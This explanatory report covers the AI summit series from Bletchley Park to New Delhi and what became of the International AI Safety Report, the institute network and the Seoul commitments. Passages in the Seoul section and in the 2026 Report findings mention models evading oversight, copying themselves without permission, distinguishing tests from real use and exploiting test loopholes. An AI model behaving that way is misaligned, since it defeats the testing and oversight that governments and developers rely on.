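# The International AI Safety Report, the network of AI safety institutes and the Seoul company commitments after the 2025 Paris summit

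## What did the AI summits set up, and what changed at Paris?

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, technology companies and researchers discuss how to handle artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and Geneva is next, in June 2027. The texts that governments agree on at the summits are political statements, not treaties, and a government that ignores one faces no penalty.

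The first two summits did, however, produce three things that their founders meant to last. The first is the International AI Safety Report (the Report), a scientific review of the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. The second is a network of government institutes that test AI models (the Network). The third is a set of safety promises by AI companies, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). Because the summits made no law, their worth depends heavily on what became of these three after the Paris summit of February 2025, when the series turned away from safety and toward innovation and investment.

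| Summit | Dates | Host | Main document | Backed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU |
| AI Action Summit | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-host | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
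| AI Impact Summit | 18–19 February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
| Geneva summit | 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | | |

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The British government called the first summit on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. The United States and China both agreed to the summit's text, the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentions that developers might fail to keep such models in line with human intentions.

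According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), several of the roughly 150 participants wanted to go further and suggested that companies' voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Another proposal was to require developers to prove a model safe before deploying it, perhaps only above a certain level of capability. The participants agreed to return to these ideas at the next summits, in South Korea and France.

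The agenda at Seoul, six months later, covered innovation and inclusivity as well as safety. Leaders met by video on the first day and ministers met on the second. The resulting texts, collected in the Australian government's *Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), have fewer signatories than the Bletchley declaration, and China is not among them, but they are more specific. The ministers said a model could pose a severe risk by helping non-state groups to get chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, for example by copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. In its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government presented this as the first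 time that countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds.

### Where the three products came from

The Report dates from the second day at Bletchley Park, when the countries present agreed to support what they then called a "State of the Science" report. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out the terms. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the report, and undertook to provide the secretariat. A group of academics, advised by a panel of national representatives, would summarise existing research on frontier AI and point out where more was needed, but make no policy or regulatory recommendations. The original plan was for a single report, due before the next summit. At Seoul, where an interim version was ready, ministers also resolved to support "future evidence-based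 reports on AI risk", which provided a basis for later editions. The Seoul leaders declared that they intended to use such assessments to guide and align their policies "where appropriate".

The Network grew out of national testing bodies. Britain announced the first, its AI Safety Institute, at Bletchley Park, where AI companies also agreed to let governments test their next models before release. By May 2024 the United States, Japan and Singapore also had institutes, according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*. At Seoul ten countries and the EU declared a "shared ambition" to link them. The Network launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya joined although it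 had not signed the leaders' text at Seoul, while Germany and Italy, which had signed, did not join in their own right. In the mission statement, given in the Canadian government's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the members planned to share research on the risks of advanced AI, work toward common testing practices (possibly through joint tests), find shared ways of interpreting test results, and bring in countries without such expertise. Each of the four plans is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The members called themselves technical organisations, and the statement gives them no power over a company or a model. Since December 2025 the Network has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

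The Seoul commitments are the only one of the three made by companies. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024 with 16 signatories, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Zhipu of China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. In the text, archived online as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, the only promise with a deadline. A safety framework explains which AI capabilities a company considers dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not bring the model's risks below the company's own limits. Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. The news service MLex (2025) identified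 them as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.AI.

Some who welcomed the commitments saw them as a first step toward law. In the UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Bengio said the promise "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, said in the same release that the commitments helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. The companies' own representatives spoke mostly of best practice and standards, although IBM's supported "effective regulation". The commitments include no penalties or inspectors, so a company that broke them risked embarrassment, most likely at the next summit.

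### Paris, February 2025

The name of the Paris meeting suggests that the turn away from safety began before Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. At Bletchley Park, the British chair had listed France among the hosts of "forthcoming AI Safety Summits", but by May 2024 the leaders at Seoul were looking forward to the "AI Action Summit". France also used the summit to attract investment. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *France's AI Action Summit*, put the commitments France announced at more than €109 billion.

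The Paris statement reflects this wider agenda. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories list six priorities, including access to AI in poorer countries, jobs, the environment and international governance. They also report the launch of a platform for "public interest" AI and what they describe as the first discussion of AI and energy at a summit. In one short paragraph on safety, they "commend" the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to cooperation on AI safety and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The only risk they then mention is to information integrity. The statement does not repeat the Bletchley warning about catastrophic harm or mention biological weapons or loss of human control.

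The Paris statement refers to the Seoul commitments, though not by name, and does not mention the Report or the Network. The companies were due to publish their safety frameworks by the summit, but the signatories did not say whether the companies had met that deadline. They also left out the risk thresholds, on which 27 governments had hoped to bring proposals to France. That is perhaps the most telling omission, because the thresholds were the part of the Seoul programme that governments had taken on themselves. The signatories did reaffirm their commitment to set up a UN scientific panel on AI and a UN Global Dialogue on AI governance.

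Sources differ slightly on the number of signatories. The Canadian copy lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, while CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs. China and India both signed. Six of the 28 countries that had backed the Bletchley Declaration are not on the list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. Nearly all the attention went to the United Kingdom, which hosted the first summit, and the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

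The British government only partly explained its refusal to sign. A spokesperson said that the statement did not offer enough "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street added that the text did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", and denied that it was following Washington, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025). Five months later a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the explanation almost word for word in the House of Lords, and pointed out that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. Taken at face value, the British complaint was that the text was too weak on security, which is different from wanting to drop the subject. The renaming of the British AI Safety Institute as the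 AI Security Institute, in the same month as the summit, fits that reading. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with, as the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported.

The American government gave no official reason, according to the Law Gazette, a magazine for English solicitors. CSIS cites reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. The best evidence of the administration's thinking is the speech Vice President JD Vance gave on 11 February, transcribed in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). Vance said he had come to talk not about AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago", but about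 AI opportunity. He said that American AI would remain the world's standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, that AI must stay free of ideological bias, and that the administration would make sure AI created jobs. He also warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* opens with the line many people remember from the speech, that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

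The Paris statement's thin treatment of safety cannot be a response to Vance's speech, although French drafters may well have had American views in mind. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) shows that EU officials had already put the statement to member states for approval, as a non-binding instrument, on 4 February, a week before he spoke. Vance did not reject international rules as such; he asked for "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI instead of strangling it. He had already left when French President Emmanuel Macron gave the closing address. Macron also called for less red tape but insisted that some regulation was necessary, the German broadcaster DW reported.

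### New Delhi, February 2026

India held the next meeting a year later under the name AI Impact Summit. It was the first in the series held in the Global South, as Nolan (2026) noted in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, and her headline gave an investment figure of $200 billion. The declaration drew more support than any earlier summit text. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 endorsers, while News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counts 88 and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* counts 91. The United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed it.

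The words "safety" and "risk" do not occur in the declaration. The nearest equivalent is a short section called "Secure and Trusted AI", in which the signatories call secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust" and say it remains important to understand "the potential security aspects" better. They also recognise "industry-led voluntary measures", a phrase broad enough to cover the Seoul commitments, but they do not name those commitments, the Report, the Network or any earlier summit. (They do mention an "International Network of AI for Science Institutions", but it is a separate project to help scientists use AI.) The word "voluntary" occurs ten times. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), the draft that EU delegations received nine days before the declaration, has the same security passage and already lacks the word "safety", so none of this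 was the result of a late cut.

Britain's decision to sign the New Delhi declaration is hard to reconcile with the reasons it gave for not signing in Paris a year earlier. The declaration offers no more than the Paris text on national security, and it is vaguer on global governance, no longer mentioning even the UN panel and dialogue. Either the British government had lowered its standard or the reasons it gave in 2025 were incomplete. American support is easier to understand, because the declaration refers throughout to national sovereignty, innovation and voluntary measures, and contains little that Vance had objected to.

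The Report and the Network can continue without a mention in the New Delhi text, because the Report has its own chair and secretariat and the Network's members are government offices with their own budgets. The companies' promises were more vulnerable, because the companies had made them at one summit with a deadline set by another, and the governments that signed in New Delhi did not ask about them. The next chance to ask will come in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reported those dates in July 2026, in its coverage of the first session of the Global Dialogue that the Paris signatories had promised.

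## What would show that the summits kept a way open to later limits on AI?

Some supporters of the summits argue that the meetings preserved the bodies and habits through which governments could one day agree to limit AI. This open-channel claim has a weak form and a strong form.

The weak form of the claim is only that the Report, the Network and the Seoul commitments still exist and that governments could use them. A government that wanted to limit AI in 2028, for example, could cite an existing scientific review, work with testing offices abroad whose staff already knew each other, and draw on company documents that already listed some capabilities as dangerous. The strong form is that these things make binding limits more likely. Showing that would require a comparison with a world in which the Bletchley Park summit never took place. Nobody can observe that world, so the evidence for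 the strong form will always be indirect.

### Supporters and doubters

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) makes a detailed case for the summits. A research group at the University of Oxford published the policy memo, which has 30 authors, just before the Paris summit. It argues that the summits filled a gap, since the G7, the OECD and the UN do not concentrate on the most capable systems, and that regular meetings pushed governments and companies to act, as with the Paris deadline for the companies' safety frameworks. It calls the regular schedule "essential for translating initial discussions into firm commitments". It also says that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies a binding law, built on the commitments from earlier summits.

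That last point is the strong form of the claim, or close to it, but the passage gives no detail about how the promises shaped the Code, which was still a draft at the time. Some of the authors also had a stake in the answer. Bengio chairs the Report, and two others worked at Google DeepMind, whose parent company had signed the Seoul commitments.

Velasco and colleagues were more cautious about the future in their memo, warning that rival initiatives could cause "political attention on the summit series to wane and its focus to drift". To prevent this, they proposed a small permanent staff, extra meetings between summits to check progress on earlier promises, and a core group of 15 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, that would deal only with advanced AI. Other countries would join a second, broader track. They thought continued political commitment would matter more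 than any of these arrangements. Their case for the summits therefore depends on both commitment and focus, and the Paris and New Delhi texts suggest that governments did not keep the focus.

Others value the summits' products but expect progress to come from elsewhere. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) described the Network as one of the series' "most tangible policy innovations". Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, wanted governments to strengthen the institutes and link them to the UN's new scientific panel. But she also wrote that efforts such as the Report had been "largely moving in isolation", and she looked to the UN to bring them together because of its international reach. If limits on AI eventually came out of the UN, supporters of the summits could give them some of the credit, though probably less than they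 would like.

The summits themselves are continuing. The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate for the next one, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, a page from OFCOM, the Swiss communications office. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*, an account of a discussion with the Swiss organisers, reports that Japan and the United Arab Emirates have expressed interest in hosting later summits. Point Zero Forum's *From Bletchley to Geneva*, the programme of a Swiss finance and technology conference, presents Geneva as the place where summit declarations could "finally become durable governance frameworks", which implies that they have not done so yet.

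### How soft law can harden, and how it can get in the way

In 2000 the legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal, later one of the main co-authors of the Oxford memo, set out the theory behind the strong form. They explained what makes international law "hard". A hard rule is legally binding and precise, and it gives a third party, such as a court, the authority to interpret and apply it. Law becomes "soft" as any of these features weakens. By this standard the Seoul commitments are about as soft as a written promise can be. They create no legal duty, let each company set its own limits, and appoint nobody to judge whether a company has kept its word.

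*Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010), a review of the research, lists several advantages of soft agreements. They are easier to negotiate, they intrude less on national sovereignty, and they let states learn and adjust when the facts are uncertain. All of these apply to AI. Soft law can also make hard law more likely. Governments that share information may come to see a problem in the same way, and repeated meetings may lead them to accept common norms. Both make it easier to gather support for a treaty. For AI, the Report could supply the common understanding, the Network agreed measurements, and the Seoul commitments a norm for a later law to enforce.

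In a passage that Shaffer and Pollack quote, Abbott and Snidal wrote that soft law "is sometimes designed as a way station to harder legalization", but that states often prefer it for its own sake, so a voluntary promise may be all that the parties wanted.

Soft law may even be an obstacle to later limits on AI. Shaffer and Pollack argue that earlier scholars overlooked how states use hard and soft law against each other. The two tend to build on each other when powerful states agree on an approach. But when those states disagree, especially over a rule that would benefit some of them at the expense of others, a state that dislikes an existing law may promote a softer text to undermine it. Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the EU over genetically modified foods, in which the two sides used both kinds of rule against each other.

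Shaffer and Pollack were not writing about AI, but their argument has a worrying parallel in AI policy. The EU has a binding AI law, while Vance used his speech in Paris to warn foreign governments against regulating American companies more tightly. Amid this disagreement, a government or company could cite the Seoul commitments as proof that no law is necessary. The summits could then have made binding limits less likely, and the strong form would be wrong in a worse way than its critics usually suggest. This risk depends largely on whether the leading states want the same thing.

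### Why survival proves little

International bodies often outlive their usefulness. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, tried to measure how often. She studied 70 international organisations that aimed to create free trade among their members, with data from 1948 to 2013. For each year, she used a standard yearbook of international organisations and a news digest to check whether each organisation had met. She then checked whether its members traded with each other as much as a gravity model predicted. Gravity models are a standard tool in economics and predict trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and ties such as a common border or language.

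An organisation counted as alive if it met and its members traded at least as much as the model predicted. If it met but trade fell short, Gray called it a zombie. If the yearbook left it out or listed it as inactive, it counted as dead, however much its members traded. About 52 percent of the organisations were alive, 38 percent were zombies and 10 percent were dead.

An organisation could pass the test for life without achieving anything, because the model predicts what countries would trade even without an agreement. Nearly two in five organisations still failed. Those counted as alive in Gray's data did not necessarily cause any of the trade among their members, so her figures, if anything, make the organisations look better than they are.

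Gray found that living organisations tended to have more independent secretariats and to be based in cities where people wanted to work, which she took as a sign that they could attract good staff. She measured a city's appeal by the hardship pay that the US State Department gives employees posted there. She also found that zombie organisations often rename themselves in the hope of revival. Efforts at Central American integration, for example, went through three names with little change in members or purpose. The new name that the Network took in December 2025 is therefore not evidence of vitality on its own.

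Her method does not fit the summits well. She designed it for organisations with a permanent office, a budget and staff, and said that treaties and looser agreements would need different criteria. The Seoul commitments are only a text. AI safety also has no equivalent of a gravity model to predict how much safety work governments and companies would have done without the summits.

The weak form of the open-channel claim can be consistent with Gray's findings, because a zombie organization may still be worth keeping. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade body, went eighteen years without a full meeting and then held one in 2012, after the Arab Spring. Gray also allowed that states may deliberately keep a body dormant until they need it, although she thought this more common in security than in trade. Gray (2026) made the point more firmly in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*,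 a later policy brief for the United Nations University. She argued that stagnation is not necessarily failure, because continued meetings can preserve legal authority, institutional memory and ways of working together until political conditions change. The summits' bodies have no legal authority to preserve, but they have memory and contacts.

A body's survival is only weak evidence that it is useful, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are 200 bodies, of which 100 are useful, meaning they could help governments agree limits on AI, and 100 are not. Over a few years, 95 of the useful bodies survive, and so do 70 of the others, because governments seldom bother to close them. Of the 165 survivors, 95 are useful, or about 58 percent. Learning that a body has survived therefore raises the probability that it is useful by only about eight points, from 50 percent to 58 percent.

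Now suppose we learn something that is five times as likely to be true of a useful body as of an empty one. If it holds for 50 of the 100 useful bodies and 10 of the 100 empty ones, then 50 of the 60 bodies it holds for are useful, and the probability of usefulness rises from 50 percent to about 83 percent. In general, we multiply the odds of usefulness by the ratio between the two likelihoods. For survival the ratio is 95 to 70, or about 1.4, and for the better evidence it is 5. Someone more sceptical, who started at 20 percent, would move to about 25 percent on learning of survival and to about 56 percent on the better evidence.

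Collapse would have been much more informative than survival. In the same example, 5 useful bodies and 30 empty ones close, so a closed body has only a 14 percent chance of having been useful. People who feared that the Paris summit would end the Report and the Network were right to watch for closure, but its absence should not reassure them much. The bodies are also too young for their survival to mean much, since the Network launched only in November 2024 and the organisations in Gray's data lasted 19 years on average.

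### Five tests

Better evidence must be something that a body that existed only in name would be unlikely to produce. The five tests below apply separately to the Report, the Network and the Seoul commitments, because one could pass a test that another failed.

| Test | Evidence that the channel is open | Evidence that it is closed or empty |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings and output | The body meets and publishes at least as much as it did at the start | Missed meetings, late or thinner publications |
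| Focus on severe risk | It still works on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control | It has moved to other subjects, such as the adoption of AI |
| Participation by leading states | The states whose companies lead in AI contribute staff and results | They stay away, or attend and contribute little |
| Use by decision-makers | Officials rely on its work when they have a decision to make | Politicians mention it in speeches |
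| Effect on binding rules | A legal duty with a penalty draws on its work in a way that one can trace | Laws develop as they would have done anyway |

Meetings and output are the easiest evidence to check but also the weakest, since the bodies Gray calls zombies also met. A fair test is to compare each body with its own past, as Gray proposes for international organisations in her 2026 brief. She also advises asking why a body has slowed down. If it lacks staff, money can revive it, but if governments no longer want its work, the channel may stay closed until they change their minds. The Seoul commitments involve no regular meetings, so the equivalent test is whether companies keep publishing and updating their safety frameworks.

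The test of focus needs some care, because a body can change its mission and still succeed. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little in trade, its original purpose, but turned to security in 1990 and, as Gray reports, built what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. A summit body could likewise do excellent work on, say, the accuracy of translation software without bringing governments any closer to limits on dangerous models. The body's own work matters more here than the wording of summit declarations, which had already moved away from severe risk.

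Participation matters because, as Shaffer and Pollack argue, soft and hard rules are most likely to build on each other when powerful states agree on an approach. For frontier AI, those states are chiefly the United States and China. A large market such as the EU can impose rules on foreign companies that sell there, but it cannot easily govern what they build and use at home. Attendance alone should count for little, since both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which committed them to almost nothing.

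Use by decision-makers is harder for a body with no real influence to fake. An official might delay a model's release because of an institute's test, or a legislator might change a bill because of the Report's findings. A minister's praise for the Report in a speech is weaker evidence, because the minister gives up nothing by offering it. Emergencies are an especially good test, because officials under pressure turn to the sources they trust and have little time for courtesy.

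A traceable effect on binding rules is the only one of the five that bears directly on the strong form, and the easiest to misread. Shaffer and Pollack cite a distinction between compliance, which is behaviour that matches a rule for whatever reason, and effectiveness, which requires that the rule caused the behaviour. A company that published a safety framework after Seoul complied with its promise even if it had already planned to publish one. Similarly, a law that resembles the Seoul commitments may have drawn on them, or both may have drawn on the same earlier ideas. Good evidence would be wording that lawmakers took from the commitments, a statement by the drafters about their sources, or a legal duty that depends on something the Network or the Report produced. The EU began writing its AI law before the first summit, so the summits cannot explain why that law exists, although they may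 explain some of its requirements.

These tests overlap, so their ratios cannot simply be multiplied together. A body that no longer meets will almost certainly fail the other tests, and decision-makers are more likely to use a body in which their own government takes part. For the last test, governments can take many years to turn a voluntary text into a binding one, so if no law can be traced to the summits by the end of 2026, that would count against the strong form without refuting it.

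## Did the International AI Safety Report continue?

The Report continued despite the change of course at the Paris summit. Its second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, a year after the first, with two shorter updates in between. However, the United States no longer backs it. In 2026 the UN also started a scientific panel on AI, with Bengio as one of its two chairs.

### Who writes it and who controls the text

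The British government, which commissioned the Report, still does the most to keep it running. The secretariat is based at the UK AI Security Institute (the UK institute), with a second team at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal that Bengio advises. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) listed eight secretariat staff at the UK institute and two at Mila. A year later there were nine and five. The Crown owns the copyright, and Britain presumably pays most of the running costs.

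When the 2025 edition appeared, British ministers committed to providing the secretariat only until countries agreed on a "suitable long-term international home", according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*. A UK government press release the same day, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, added that talks at the UN, in the Network and elsewhere would inform the choice. A year later nobody had announced a new home. When the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report (2026) released the 2026 edition, it still named the British government as commissioner and the UK institute as the seat of the secretariat. The British government could therefore seriously disrupt the Report by reassigning a few staff.

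The rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) give the chair, not Britain, the final say on the Report's scope, authors and content, down to the wording. Governments that attended the Bletchley summit each nominate one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice for each edition and comments on drafts. The chair and the secretariat seek consensus on the panel, and if they fail the chair decides. Members who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The rules keep the original ban on policy recommendations.

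The government wrote these rules for the interim report and the 2025 edition and planned to review them before any later edition. Little seems to have changed in practice. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the second edition, state that the writing team had full discretion over the content and that the panel gave only technical feedback.

The government has said that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, inspired the Report. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. An unwilling government can delay or weaken a sentence, but once it has approved the text it can hardly dispute the science in later negotiations. Governments do not approve any part of the Report, so Bengio's team can publish faster and more bluntly, and no government can block a finding. However, this also means that governments have not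 accepted the findings, which is a real weakness if the Report is to support a treaty one day.

AI companies also comment on drafts. The reviewers of the 2025 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The British government says that neither industry nor governments had any influence over the content. That is true in the sense that they did not control it, but the writers considered every comment and accepted those they found useful, as is normal for a scientific review.

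### From the interim report to the second edition

The interim report came out in May 2024, and the full version was due by the end of that year. The full version appeared on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit opened.

By then the report was already slightly out of date. The writers had stopped work on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI announced early test results for its new model o3, which did far better than any earlier model on several hard tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. In a chair's note added at the front, Bengio wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on one test that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the team assessed the risks.

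The team responded to this problem with the Key Update, a short report on recent developments. Bengio and the two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, argued in an opinion article, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, that a single annual report could no longer keep up. The first Key Update, published on 15 October 2025, covered new capabilities and what they meant for the risks. The second followed on 25 November and covered risk management and technical safeguards, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). Neither update was part of the original plan.

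The 2026 edition came out two weeks before the New Delhi summit. Clare and Prunkl had taken over as lead writers from Sören Mindermann and Daniel Privitera, who led the 2025 edition and stayed on as advisers. The chair remained the same. The chair's office gave no date for a third edition when it released the second, but the British government seems to expect one, since it has withdrawn its web page for the 2025 edition and directs readers to the Report's new website for "updates and future reports".

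### What changed between the two editions

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 29 January 2025 | 3 February 2026 |
| Pages before the reference list | 229 | 156 |
| Contributing experts | 96 | More than 100 |
| Countries with a nominee on the panel | 30 | 29 |
| Organisations with a nominee | EU, OECD, UN | EU, OECD, UN |
| Scope | Risks of general-purpose AI, including bias, privacy, copyright and the environment | "Emerging risks" from the most capable systems |
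| Main finding on capabilities | Rapid gains, notably in programming and scientific reasoning | Further gains in mathematics, coding and autonomous work, but still uneven |
| Main finding on safeguards | Many challenges remain, but some research is promising | Improving, but fallible; testing before release has become harder |

The main text shrank by about a third because whole subjects were deliberately cut. The 2025 edition had separate sections on bias, the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition has no separate section on any of these, but it adds one on human autonomy, including the effect of AI on people's skills and judgement. It still covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by a British research group,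 counts 1,451 references in the report's 220 pages.

Bengio said the Report's scope was narrower because risks at the frontier are the most uncertain, which makes a careful review especially useful there, and because a narrower Report would complement other efforts such as the UN panel. The writers dropped most of the wider subjects and kept severe risk, which moved the Report in the opposite direction from the summits. The Report did better on focus in 2026 than in 2025.

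The change had a drawback. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* pointed out that the report now covers discrimination only briefly. The Indian hosts were especially interested in the gap between rich and poor countries, and the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw called in one of the forewords for fair access to computing power and data. Governments that worry more about being left out may lose interest in a report that concentrates on dangers from a few rich companies' models.

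Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Leading models had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems but still struggled to count the objects in a picture. Bengio and colleagues thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly stall, slow down, continue at the same rate or speed up sharply.

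The report's evidence on misuse came largely from companies. Several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Security analyses by AI companies indicated that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI tools in cyberattacks. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the report described early signs of behaviour such as evading oversight, in systems not yet capable enough to make it a serious threat. It also reported wide disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control is. The report predates the AI incidents of summer 2026.

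The International AI Safety Report found that models have become better at telling a test from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. This is a problem for any government institute whose work is testing models. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but the report's team, which had more than 100 experts and a government secretariat, found too little evidence on how far companies were meeting their voluntary commitments, including those made in Seoul.

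The International AI Safety Report calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may lock in measures that do not work, and if they wait for firm evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Supporters of the summits make a similar argument, that governments need to build understanding before they need rules. But the report takes no position on when governments should stop waiting, because it is barred from making policy recommendations.

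### What the United States withdrew from

When the 2026 edition appeared, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back it. He said American officials had commented on earlier versions but did not sign the final one. He regretted this because he thought wider agreement was better, but the Report did not depend on American support. The US Commerce Department, whose name had appeared in the 2025 edition, did not answer a request for comment.

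Governments do not literally sign the Report. Both editions carry a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. A government can nominate a panel member and let its name appear on the list, and the published lists show when the American name disappeared.

In January 2025 the list of panel members had 30 countries, including the United States, whose nominee was Saif Khan of the Commerce Department. The UK government's July 2025 list, *International AI Safety Report*, still included an American nominee, now Abby Warren, a lawyer in the same department. The Commerce Department therefore had a seat almost six months into Trump's second term, and the change of nominee suggests that officials had filled it deliberately. The October update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), still described a panel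 of 30 countries. By February 2026 the United States was no longer on the panel, but the other 29 countries remained and no new country had joined.

The chair's office referred to nominees from "more than 30 countries and international organisations", which is correct only because the EU, the OECD and the UN bring the total to 32. Readers could not tell from that phrase that a country had left. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), on Bengio's website, gives the figure as 29 nations.

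The Report lost little expertise through the withdrawal because American researchers and companies stayed involved. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped write the 2026 edition. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the draft, as they had a year earlier, and this time OpenAI did too.

It is unclear why the US government withdrew. It may have objected to the content, or it may just have been leaving international bodies, as it did around the same time with the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. Two facts are weak evidence that it objected to the content or the subject. American officials commented on drafts, and the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration two weeks after the Report came out. A government that was avoiding all joint statements on AI would have done neither. The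 UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a summary of the process last updated in July 2025, mentions that panel members could have dissenting views noted in the text, but the United States apparently preferred not to appear in it at all.

The loss matters more for later negotiations than for the science, since American officials can still read the Report. But if governments discuss limits on AI, the United States could say that it never supported this account of the risks, and most of the companies those limits would need to bind are American.

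### China's part

China stayed on the panel. Its nominee in January 2025, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was still listed in July, and China is among the 29 countries in the 2026 edition. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing, were senior advisers to both editions, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, helped write both.

This does not mean that the Chinese government has adopted the findings. Its nominee was an academic, whereas the American ones came from a government department, and a nomination does not commit a government to anything. Zhipu, the only Chinese company among the industry reviewers in 2025, is not on the 2026 list. The Report did attract some academic interest in China. In *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, a short commentary from a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, Liu and Yuan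 (2026) introduced the Report to Chinese readers and asked whether the world had become safer since the first edition. China's participation looks steady but limited. Even so, China is on the panel and the United States is not, which few at Bletchley Park would have predicted.

### How governments have used it

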